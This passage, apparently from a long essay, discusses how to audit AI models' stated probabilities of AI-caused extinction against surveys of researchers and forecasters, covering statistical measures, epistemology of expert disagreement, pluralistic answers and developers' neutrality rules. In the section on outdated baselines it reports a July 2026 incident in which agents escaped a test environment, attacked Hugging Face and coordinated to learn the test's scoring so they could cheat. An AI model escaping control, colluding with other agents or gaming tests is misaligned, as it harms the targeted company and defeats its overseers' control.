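Both ratios fail when somebody answers 0%, because any positive number is infinitely many times larger than zero. This is a problem for AI risk, where, according to a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, seven people in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the other superforecasters and experts combined, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. That range includes a 10% answer, but it also includes almost any answer a model might plausibly give.

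Percentiles avoid the problem of zeros and change less abruptly than the median. Across the three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, about 53% of the researchers answered below 10% in 2023 and 49% did in 2024. The median doubled between those years, but the percentile of a 10% answer fell by only four points. An auditor checking whether a model's answer is unusual should prefer the percentile, which shows that a 10% answer was ordinary in both years.

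### Comparing whole distributions

Santurkar and colleagues developed a method that, unlike any of these measures, captures the fact that researchers disagree with each other far more than models do. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and recorded the probability that each of nine models gave to each answer option. For each question, they then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and the American public's.

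The options are numbered in order from 1 to N, so moving a tenth of the answers by one step adds 0.1 to the distance. Dividing the distance by N − 1, its maximum, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The final score is the average over all questions.

This measure was chosen because the answer options are ordered. Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all". Total variation, a simpler measure, adds up the gaps between the two distributions at each option and halves the sum. It gives both models the worst possible score, because neither gives the answer that people gave.

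Later work has kept the method and tested how much results depend on it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Wasserstein distance to survey scales that run from 1 to 10. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, reports both the Wasserstein distance and total variation. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) uses total variation for its main results and reaches the same main conclusion with a normalised Wasserstein distance. The normalised Wasserstein distance can never exceed total variation, because no answer can move further than the length of the scale. Scores from the two measures therefore can't be compared with each other.

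The method can be applied to probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. If a model always answers 10%, its Wasserstein distance from the researchers is the average gap between 10% and each researcher's answer. Given the researchers' 2024 quartiles (1%, 10% and 25%) and mean (18.3%), this distance is between about 13 and 18 percentage points, which gives a score between 0.82 and 0.87. The 241 models' answers vary slightly from 10%, which could change the distance by less than five points.

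A model that always answers 0% also scores well, at 0.82, because its distance from the researchers is their mean answer, 18.3 points. A model that matches the researchers' median exactly may therefore score hardly better than one that always answers 0%. Most of the distance comes from the minority of researchers who gave very high answers, which are far from any constant low answer. For AI risk, an auditor should report the distance alongside the median and the percentile.

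The lack of spread fits what Santurkar and colleagues found on other subjects. Models trained on human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups, and one gave President Biden more than 99% approval. The Biden figure reflects the spread of one model's answers, whereas Kauk measured the spread between models, but in both cases the models varied much less than people. The 90% ranges from Kauk's models don't make up for this, because they show how unsure a single model is, while the researchers' spread shows how much people disagree.

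Santurkar and colleagues warn developers against treating their score as a target to maximise. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) shows that the score can be raised by training models on survey responses, which brought their answers closer to people's across many groups and survey rounds. Doing the same with the AI Impacts data would make a model's answers match the researchers' distribution without improving its knowledge of AI risk. How far an assistant's answers currently differ from the spread of human opinion is a separate question from whether they ought to match it.

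### Pooling different estimates

If an auditor pools several baselines instead of picking one, the pooling method can change the verdict as much as the choice of group can.

If two forecasters put the risk at 0.4% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.2%. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of their odds and convert it back to a probability. The odds are 0.00402 and 0.111, and the square root of their product is 0.0211, which is a probability of about 2.1%. An answer of 10% from a model is about twice the ordinary average and nearly five times the estimate from the geometric mean.

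The geometric mean has the advantage that, if both forecasters learn something that triples their odds, they get the same result whether they pool their estimates before or after updating. By contrast, the ordinary average gives 13.1% if they update first and 14.1% if they average first.

The drawback is that the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny numbers. If the first forecaster had said 0.004% instead of 0.4%, the average would have barely moved, from 5.2% to 5.0%, but the geometric mean would have fallen tenfold, to 0.2%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other answers are, and the tournament had seven of them. Researchers usually drop such answers or replace them with a small positive number, and the size of that number then affects the result. Someone who thinks people are careless about the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million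 should prefer the average, while someone who thinks forecasters mean their small numbers has good reason to prefer the geometric mean.

Pooling across the groups in the table adds a worse problem, because their estimates concern different events. The superforecasters' 0.38% is for extinction by 2100, the researchers' 10% from 2024 is for extinction or disempowerment at any time, and the summit's 25% is for extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100. The three have an average of 11.8% and a geometric mean of odds of about 5%, so the models' 10% is below the average and twice the geometric mean. But neither pooled figure is the probability of any identifiable event.

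Even within one survey, combining answers involves choices that readers rarely see. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) makes this point about the AI Impacts forecasts of dates, where analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Probabilities of catastrophe are simpler because they need no fitted curves, but the analyst still has to choose between the median and the mean.

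### Are the models repeating published surveys?

The match between the models' median and the researchers' 2024 median would be more impressive if the models had reached it independently, but Kauk thinks they probably did not. The question and its published results may well have been in their training data, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The share of answers that draw on such sources could be higher, since Kauk did not analyse the reasoning some models produce before they reply. The required format also put the number before the explanation, so a model that answered without reasoning explained its estimate only after giving it.

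The models can't have copied the 10% from the 2024 survey, because AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026, and about half of the 241 models had come out before March. But they could have arrived at 10% from earlier text. The loss-of-control version of the question had a median of 10% in both 2022 and 2023, Hinton's range starts at 10%, and 10% is roughly midway between the 2023 survey's median of 5% and its mean of 16.2%. A model that blended these figures would produce about the same number as the 2024 researchers without exercising any judgement.

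This affects how much weight the answers deserve as evidence. If 241 people read the same weather forecast and each says it will rain, their agreement is no stronger evidence of rain than the forecast itself. The growing agreement among newer models could reflect increasing confidence, but it could also result from developers training on more of the same text and correcting their models in more similar ways.

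Kauk also suggests that models may be starting to know something about their own abilities. Other studies have found that models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly. If this ability grew with capability, it might explain why expensive models give higher estimates. Kauk says the data are consistent with this idea but don't establish it. The copying explanation seems more likely, since it relies only on what models are already known to do. In 2022, Anthropic's models denied that there was an existential threat, and the change since then also suggests that a model's answer depends heavily on the text and training its developer used.

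Kauk suggests checking whether stated risks rise with measured capabilities and whether they persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. The second test is expensive, and only a developer could do it.

The AI Impacts surveys allow an easier test, because researchers gave catastrophe from loss of control over AI a higher median probability than catastrophe from any AI cause, even though the second includes the first. A model that worked out its own probabilities should not rate the narrower event as more likely. If models make the same mistake as the researchers when asked the two questions in separate conversations, they are probably repeating the surveys, or at least reacting to the wording just as people do.

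Copying survey figures is only a fault if the user wanted an independent estimate. A model asked what researchers believe should give the survey figure, 5% or 10%, with the year and the spread of responses. If it blends a median, a mean and a few famous people's guesses into a figure of 10%, it reports none of them accurately.

### How baselines go out of date

The models answered on 6 November 2026. The tournament forecasts date from 2022, the researchers' latest answers from December 2024, the summit's from February 2026 and the panel's from May and June 2026. All these human estimates predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Smartmania, an outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the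 test was scored so that they could cheat.

How far such an incident should move an estimate depends on how surprising it was. Suppose a researcher put the risk at 10% and thought an incident like this was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. The researcher's odds should then double from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%. A researcher who had expected agents to misbehave in tests in either kind of world should not change their estimate. No survey has collected probabilities since July, so nobody knows which reaction is more common. The Cybernews survey in October measured how plausible researchers found a major risk, but did not collect probabilities.

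Individual statements suggest that some people have become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A note in Klainerman gives the highest figure, a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people chose to speak during an alarming month, and those whose estimates stayed the same had less reason to do so.

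A baseline can also shift when nobody changes their mind about how dangerous each scenario is. The median panel expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose an expert holds both views and considers only these two scenarios. If fast progress led the expert to raise the chance of the rapid scenario from 20% to 60%, their overall estimate would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives possible reasons why the Harvard audience's estimates were so much higher than the researchers', including the passage of more than two years in which AI capabilities advanced considerably.

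Some verdicts in the table would probably hold with newer survey data, but others might not. The researchers' mean was well above 10% in 2023 and rose by about two points by the end of 2024, so the models are still below it unless it has since fallen a long way. A fall in the researchers' estimates would break the models' exact match with their median more easily than a rise would. Only 51% of the 2024 respondents answered 10% or more, so a small fall would take the median below 10%, and the models would then overstate the risk. The median can rise above 10% only if more than half of the researchers answer above 10%, and many of that 51% probably chose exactly 10%, so a modest increase in worry since 2024 could leave the median where it was.

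The models' answers also go out of date, since they had no web access and could use only text from before their training ended. Kauk found no clear trend by release date. The models' odds rose by about 6% a year, with a margin of error from an 8% fall to a 22% rise. Over roughly 14 months, the odds implied by the researchers' mean rose by about 16%, which is within that margin, while the odds implied by their median doubled. The data can't show whether models are keeping up with researchers, but the models don't appear to have followed the jump in the median.

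Rerunning the models takes a day and costs less than the $50 that AI Impacts has paid a single respondent. Surveying researchers takes much longer, and the last survey's results came out 21 months after they answered it. Unless AI Impacts or someone else publishes faster, auditors will keep comparing new models with old survey answers.

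## What counts as a neutral answer when experts disagree

Even an up-to-date survey shows only how far a model's answer is from a group's, not whether the model should match that group. Suppose a user asks an assistant a rough everyday version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question, "How likely is AI to wipe out humanity or permanently take control away from it?" The assistant could give the single estimate that the evidence best supports. It could vary its reply from user to user so that its answers spread as some group's do, which is distribution matching. It could give a range-covering answer, reporting the main reasonable positions and who holds them. Or it could decline to give a number. All four have some claim to be neutral, but they produce very different replies.

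### One best estimate

An assistant that follows the single-estimate standard might reply, "About 10%, but I'm very unsure, and anything from 1% to 40% seems reasonable." The best argument for replying this way is that it answers the question. A patient who asks a surgeon about the odds of surviving an operation wants the surgeon's judgement, not a summary of what other surgeons think. A definite estimate is also easy to criticise, because anyone can compare it with a baseline.

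The main objection is that the assistant has to decide whose judgement to trust. A model's estimate of AI risk comes mostly from text that people wrote, probably including the published surveys, rather than from direct experience. This puts it in much the same position as a novice who has read many experts and can't check any of them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

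Novices usually can't judge technical arguments directly, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. He warns that a polished debater can create the same impression without knowing more. This test doesn't produce a winner on AI risk, where four months of organised argument in the 2022 tournament left both sides with roughly the views they started with.

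Goldman shows that counting experts is misleading unless each additional expert would be less likely to agree with a mistaken belief than with a correct one. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that she believes it should double a novice's odds on the claim. A second expert who is just as reliable and reached the same belief independently doubles the odds again, to four times the original. But if the second expert would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, the odds stay at twice the original, and a thousand more like him would not change them.

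Many prominent safety researchers say that Yudkowsky shaped their decision to enter the field, and superforecasters have discussed forecasts with each other for years. Agreement within either group is therefore weaker evidence than the group's size suggests, though it is probably stronger than one person's opinion. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. If Coady is right, the number of experts on each side should count for somewhat more, but a novice still has to decide whose opinions to include.

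Credentials don't help much in deciding which experts to trust, because degrees certify knowledge of machine learning and tournament results certify skill at short-term forecasting, but no credential certifies skill at forecasting extinction. Experts' interests are a little more informative. Lab employees earn their living from AI, and safety researchers work in a field whose funding depends on people taking the danger seriously. Goldman warns that whole research communities may exaggerate their findings to attract money, and that outsiders find this hard to detect. Superforecasters have the least obvious stake in the answer, which is a reason to trust them a bit more.

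Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can therefore recognise the expertise of someone who keeps getting such predictions right. Forecasts of human extinction can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be left to check them. The nearest substitute is the record on AI progress, which slightly favours the experts over the superforecasters. The superforecasters, however, have fewer obvious conflicts of interest. Goldman's tests can therefore change how much weight a novice gives each group, but they don't settle which group to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that philosophers should give up on the problem.

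### Equal weight for whom?

A novice who can't choose between experts might treat them all alike. Philosophers have debated a closely related proposal, the equal weight view. On this view, someone who disagrees with an epistemic peer, a person about equally good at judging the question, should give the peer's opinion the same weight as their own. In an example from Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, one person gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and a peer gives it 0.1, so on the equal weight view both should move to 0.3.

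Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that when two people who consider each other equally good judges disagree, each should be only 50% sure of being right. Suppose two such friends watch a close horse race, and each is confident that a different horse won. If each could reasonably be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed, then after many races each would be almost certain of being the better judge, without having checked a single result. Elga considers this absurd. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that because everyone responds imperfectly to incomplete evidence, people should often become much less confident when other competent people disagree with them.

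Kelly accepts that the equal weight view works for two equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees, but rejects it as a general rule. In one of his cases, two people have the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.7 while the other gives it slightly less. Each recognises that the other's number is also reasonable. The equal weight view requires both to change their numbers, and Kelly sees no reason why they should. Its defenders can answer this objection by adopting the uniqueness thesis, the claim that a body of evidence always supports exactly one level of confidence.

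According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence justifies only one probability for a given claim. If that is false, several probabilities of AI catastrophe may be reasonable on the same evidence, and an assistant that reports a range may be giving a complete answer. If it is true, only one of the reported figures can be right, and listing them all doesn't help the user identify it. It is hard to believe that the present evidence supports 4% and rules out 5%. But 0.4% and 25% are far enough apart that they probably can't both be reasonable responses to the same evidence, so at least some of the experts are probably making a mistake.

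Another complaint is that the equal weight view undermines itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many philosophers reject it, so anyone who believes it would have to lower their confidence in it.

A more practical problem for an assistant is that the view doesn't specify who the peers are. Elga explains what to do with an advisor's opinion once you have settled how far to trust the advisor, but he says he has "no substantive answer" to the question of how far that should be. Anyone applying his rule to AI risk must first decide whether superforecasters, machine-learning researchers and safety researchers are peers.

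Anyone averaging expert estimates also has to decide whether to give equal weight to groups or to people. The mean estimate was 18.3% among researchers in 2024 and 34% among the 59 attendees of the 2026 safety summit, who answered a slightly different question. Weighting the two groups equally gives about 26%. Weighting every person equally gives about 19%, because the roughly 1,500 researchers outnumber the attendees by about 25 to 1. Adding superforecasters as a third equally weighted group would lower the 26% figure.

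Elga's treatment of political disagreement suggests that this difficulty will persist. He imagines Ann and Beth disagreeing about abortion. Ann doesn't regard Beth as a peer because she thinks Beth is wrong about linked questions, such as whether humans have souls. If Ann set aside her views on all the linked questions, she would have no basis for judging Beth's reliability. Elga concludes that the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to suspend judgement.

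In the dispute over AI risk, too, people's views affect which experts they trust. Someone who thinks the frequency of past disasters is a good guide to the future will trust superforecasters, while someone who thinks machines smarter than people would make the past irrelevant will not. Many people who favour moving towards their peers' views also accept a principle called Independence. As *From Independence to Conciliationism* states it, we should assess another person's credentials without relying on the reasoning behind our own belief. That would stop a sceptic from dismissing safety researchers merely for being worried, but the sceptic would still need other grounds for ranking them, and Goldman's tests provide few. King's *Disagreement: A Good Peer is Hard to Find* questions how often the people who disagree with us really are our peers. Choosing the peers on AI risk already means choosing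 a baseline, so the equal weight view can't make that choice.

### Matching the spread of a group

Under distribution matching, the assistant might tell one user "1%", the next "10%" and a third "30%". If the target were the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2024, about a quarter of users would hear 1% or less and another quarter would hear 25% or more. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) calls this distributional pluralism and defines it as a match between a model's distribution over answers and a target population's.

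The best argument for distribution matching is that it keeps an assistant from presenting a divided field as having a single opinion. In Kauk's study, the models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, and Kauk cites the wider concern that language models make people's expression and thought more uniform. If every assistant answered 10%, most people would no longer hear the view of the quarter of researchers who say 1% or less.

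The main objection to distribution matching is that each user hears only one of the answers. A user who hears 1% doesn't know that another heard 30%, and neither learns that the experts disagree. A newspaper that printed a different, randomly chosen economist's forecast in each copy would represent the profession accurately across the print run but mislead almost every reader. Distribution matching makes more sense when someone sees all the answers together, such as a researcher testing a questionnaire on a model before sending it to people.

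Comparing the distribution of a model's answers with that of experts' answers is harder when the answers are probabilities. *VITAL* (2025), a test of models on health questions, compares expected and actual distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Like total variation, it doesn't measure how far apart the answers are, so an auditor using it on AI risk would first have to sort the probabilities into broad bands, and the choice of bands would affect the score.

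### Reporting who holds which view

An answer that covers the range might read: "Experts disagree, and surveys have asked them about different events. Among machine-learning researchers surveyed in December 2024, the median estimate was 10% for extinction or permanent loss of control. A quarter said 1% or less, and about a quarter said 25% or more. In a 2022 tournament, experienced forecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, and AI experts put it at 3%. At a 2026 meeting of leaders in AI safety, the median estimate was 25%, but that covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100. Nobody has a track record of predicting such events."

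The best argument for this answer is that the assistant doesn't have to decide who is right. The user can check every figure, see that the field is divided, and give more weight to whichever group seems more trustworthy. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls this approach Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. It also describes steerable pluralism, in which a model takes on a particular perspective. A user who trusts superforecasters could then choose their own baseline by asking for the superforecasters' view.

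Answers that cover a range of expert views are longer, and a user who has to make a decision may still want to know what the assistant thinks. A more serious objection is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Klainerman notes estimates of more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, about 50% from Geoffrey Irving and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams. An assistant that covered this range would name its sources and report a real disagreement, but it would omit every low estimate. Surveys are a better basis than public statements because they include people who would never have spoken to a journalist.

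Developers can train models to answer this way. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover the range of views. It describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, that combined a general model with several models representing particular communities, then used another model to merge their views. Those extra models may not be necessary, since the *VITAL* study found that simply prompting a model worked better than Modular Pluralism on health questions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also lists prompting among the methods researchers have explored.

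It is easier to measure whether an answer mentions each view than whether it gives each view the right weight. *VITAL* uses a second model to calculate the percentage of relevant values that an answer mentions. By that measure, an answer that gave equal space to a view held by half the experts and a view held by one in a hundred would get full marks. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests stating how much support each position has, but adds that the models of the time struggled to do so. On AI risk, surveys already show how expert opinion is distributed, so an assistant only has to report the percentiles accurately.

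### When balance misleads

An answer that lists several positions without saying how well supported each one is risks false balance, which is presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or the experts favour one. The standard example is climate coverage. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) analysed coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They concluded that the journalistic norm of balance had helped public discussion diverge from scientific discussion. In ScienceBlog's account of the study, Maxwell Boykoff says that the newspapers "significantly downplayed scientific understanding" of the human role in global warming by giving equal time to opposing views.

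The comparison with AI risk only partly holds. Most climate scientists agreed that people were warming the planet, and the newspapers hid that agreement. Machine-learning researchers have no dominant view about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so an assistant that reported only their median would be closer to the opposite error of suggesting a consensus that doesn't exist.

An assistant can still create false balance by describing the debate as a contest between people who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity and people who think there is no danger. Nearly three-quarters of the 2024 respondents put the risk below 25%, and at least three-quarters put it at 1% or more, so most researchers hold neither position. A neutral answer has to include the views between these extremes.

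Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers gave false balance but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff's 2004 study confused what the science says with what ought to be done. The study treated scientists' agreement that immediate action was necessary as part of what the press should report. The same confusion is possible with AI. Researchers' estimates of the danger don't settle whether governments should slow development, and the respondents in 2024 split almost evenly between wanting a faster, slower or unchanged pace. But 72% of them wanted more safety research, so an assistant would give false balance if it presented that as equally controversial.

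### Declining to give a number

The remaining option is to reply, "I can't give you a meaningful probability. Nobody has observed an event like this, so any number I gave would be a guess." The best argument for this reply is Gold's argument against quantifying AI risk at all, which is that such numbers look like measurements but aren't. An assistant that refuses at least avoids giving millions of people a guess they may mistake for an expert finding.

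The main objection to treating refusal as neutral is that it withholds information. The user could have learned that researchers disagree, that few of them dismiss the danger, and that forecasters give lower estimates than researchers do. Also, if an assistant gives the odds of an asteroid strike but won't discuss the odds of an AI catastrophe, the user may conclude that the AI risk is negligible or that the company has something to hide.

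*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) argues that no response can be completely neutral, because neutrality is subjective and training data, algorithms and users' own behaviour all introduce bias. It says developers should still approximate neutrality, and proposes eight techniques that apply to a single answer, to one system's behaviour as a whole, or to all the AI models in use. The techniques for single answers include refusal and "reasonable pluralism", which closely resembles giving an answer that covers the range of views.

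*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports tests of nine models on 7,314 political queries. Refusals scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness, while reasonable pluralism scored well for fairness but risked giving people too much information. The trade-off probably also applies to questions about the probability of extinction. Unlike many political questions, these have a factual answer, even if nobody knows it, but a refusal is just as uninformative.

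*Embracing Contradiction* also describes John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. An assistant can follow the same procedure for every contested question, and its developer can aim not to favour any side. But Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible, and AI risk is a good example. An hour of argument raised the Harvard audience's mean estimate by about six points, so any answer an assistant repeats to millions of people, including a refusal, will probably change some of their views.

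A milder refusal, in which the assistant reports other people's estimates but declines to give its own, avoids much of the objection. It differs from the range-covering answer above by a single sentence, and a developer who wants to avoid both false precision and unhelpfulness could reasonably adopt it.

### The developers' own rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, which the company publishes, as its formal framework for how models should behave. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the document also forbids steering users by emphasising some perspectives and omitting others. On climate policy, for instance,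 the assistant should present both economic and environmental arguments.

Of the four standards, the range-covering answer is closest to these rules. An assistant that replied "10%" and nothing else would leave out most of the perspectives on AI risk. But Kauk's study doesn't show that OpenAI's models break these rules, because the prompt required one best estimate in a fixed format. Asking in everyday words, without a required format, would show which standard the assistants follow with ordinary users.

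Anthropic's stated aim is "political even-handedness", and Fortune (2025) reports that the company wants its assistant, Claude, to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". One trait that Anthropic has used in training is presenting objective data without suggesting that the user needs to change their mind. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that another trait encourages answers that would not identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Together these amount to a range-covering answer combined with the milder form of refusal, in which the assistant explains the positions without revealing its own.

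Anthropic tests a model's political even-handedness by giving it pairs of requests on the same subject from opposing political sides and comparing the two responses. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) explains that the evaluation considers how well the model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. By Anthropic's own measurements in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its own testing found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models.

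The results depend partly on the grader. Anthropic used Claude to grade the answers, then checked a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one was neutral and polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether that counts as even-handed depends on the definition, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

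Testing whether a model argues both sides of the AI risk debate equally well doesn't show whether it overstates or understates the risk. An auditor could ask a model for one essay arguing that the danger is exaggerated and another arguing that it is underrated, then compare their quality. A model could write both equally well and still tell every user that the probability of extinction is 0.01%, or 60%.

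The political setting also partly explains why Anthropic's tests look for differences between left and right. Fortune notes that the company highlighted its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". AI risk used to fit the left-right division badly, but American liberals now worry about it much more than conservatives do. If the gap keeps widening, a rule that Claude must not sound liberal or conservative could discourage it from giving any estimate of the risk, high or low, because any number would seem partisan.

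### Who chooses the yardstick

An AI developer shapes its model's answer by choosing the model's training data, including text about the dangers of AI. If the developer also chooses the baseline, it can train the model towards that baseline and then report a perfect match. The match would show that the training worked, but not that the baseline was a good one.

Changing the baseline can produce almost any verdict on the same model. If a model puts the risk at 10%, its developer could accurately call that too high, too low or exactly right, depending on the group it chose as the baseline. Someone who wants to reassure regulators would choose a different group from someone who wants to advertise the power of their product.

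Goldman reports a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' researchers distorted their results, because companies may have sponsored trials only of drugs that already looked promising. But choosing what to test in this way still favours the sponsor. Choosing a baseline can bias a result in the same way, without any dishonesty, if people pick whichever reasonable-looking comparison turns out well for them.

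Published rules are a partial safeguard because outsiders can hold a company to them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* pointed out that a company could later follow different rules in secret without breaking any promise, unless it had committed to keeping the published document complete. The commenter also wanted companies to publish the rules for models they use only internally. Those rules matter for AI risk because staff may ask such a model how dangerous the next system is.

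One remedy for self-serving comparisons is to name the baseline before testing, as medical researchers register a trial before it starts. The announcement would have to include the question's wording, the group, the summary of its answers, the measure of distance and the gap that counts as overstating or understating. Otherwise the developer could still choose among several medians, means and ratios afterwards. This works less well than in medicine because a developer can find out the result in advance almost for free. At the average price of a request in Kauk's study, asking a model the question 1,000 times would cost about $10. The survey medians are public, so the developer could privately compare its model with every baseline and announce the most flattering one. Naming the baseline in advance helps much more if the developer does it before training the model, or if somebody else does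 it.

Reporting several baselines leaves the auditor little choice over which to use. The auditor would ask the model each survey's own question, using the same list of surveys for every model, and report all the comparisons side by side. The drawback is that a typical model will get a mixed verdict. The groups' medians run from below 1% to 25%, so a model that answers anywhere in between will be above some and below others. Only a model with an extreme answer, such as 0.01% or 60%, would clearly differ from all of them. This method can't detect a small bias, but when experts disagree this much, probably nobody can establish one.

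Outside auditors have no product to protect when they choose a baseline, and Kauk's study showed that they don't always need the developer's help. Anthropic has open-sourced its even-handedness test, so outsiders can rerun it too, with a different grader if they like. Without the developer's help, though, they can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether a model was trained to match a baseline. They also can't test models the company hasn't released.

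Auditors have opinions too. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys objected to the organisers' links to effective altruism, and would presumably raise the same objection to an audit by the same people. An auditor who relies on the developer for fees or access has a conflict of interest much like the developer's own. Pairing auditors who disagree might help. A sceptic and a safety researcher could settle the wording, baselines and thresholds before either sees a model's answer, and publish any remaining disagreements.
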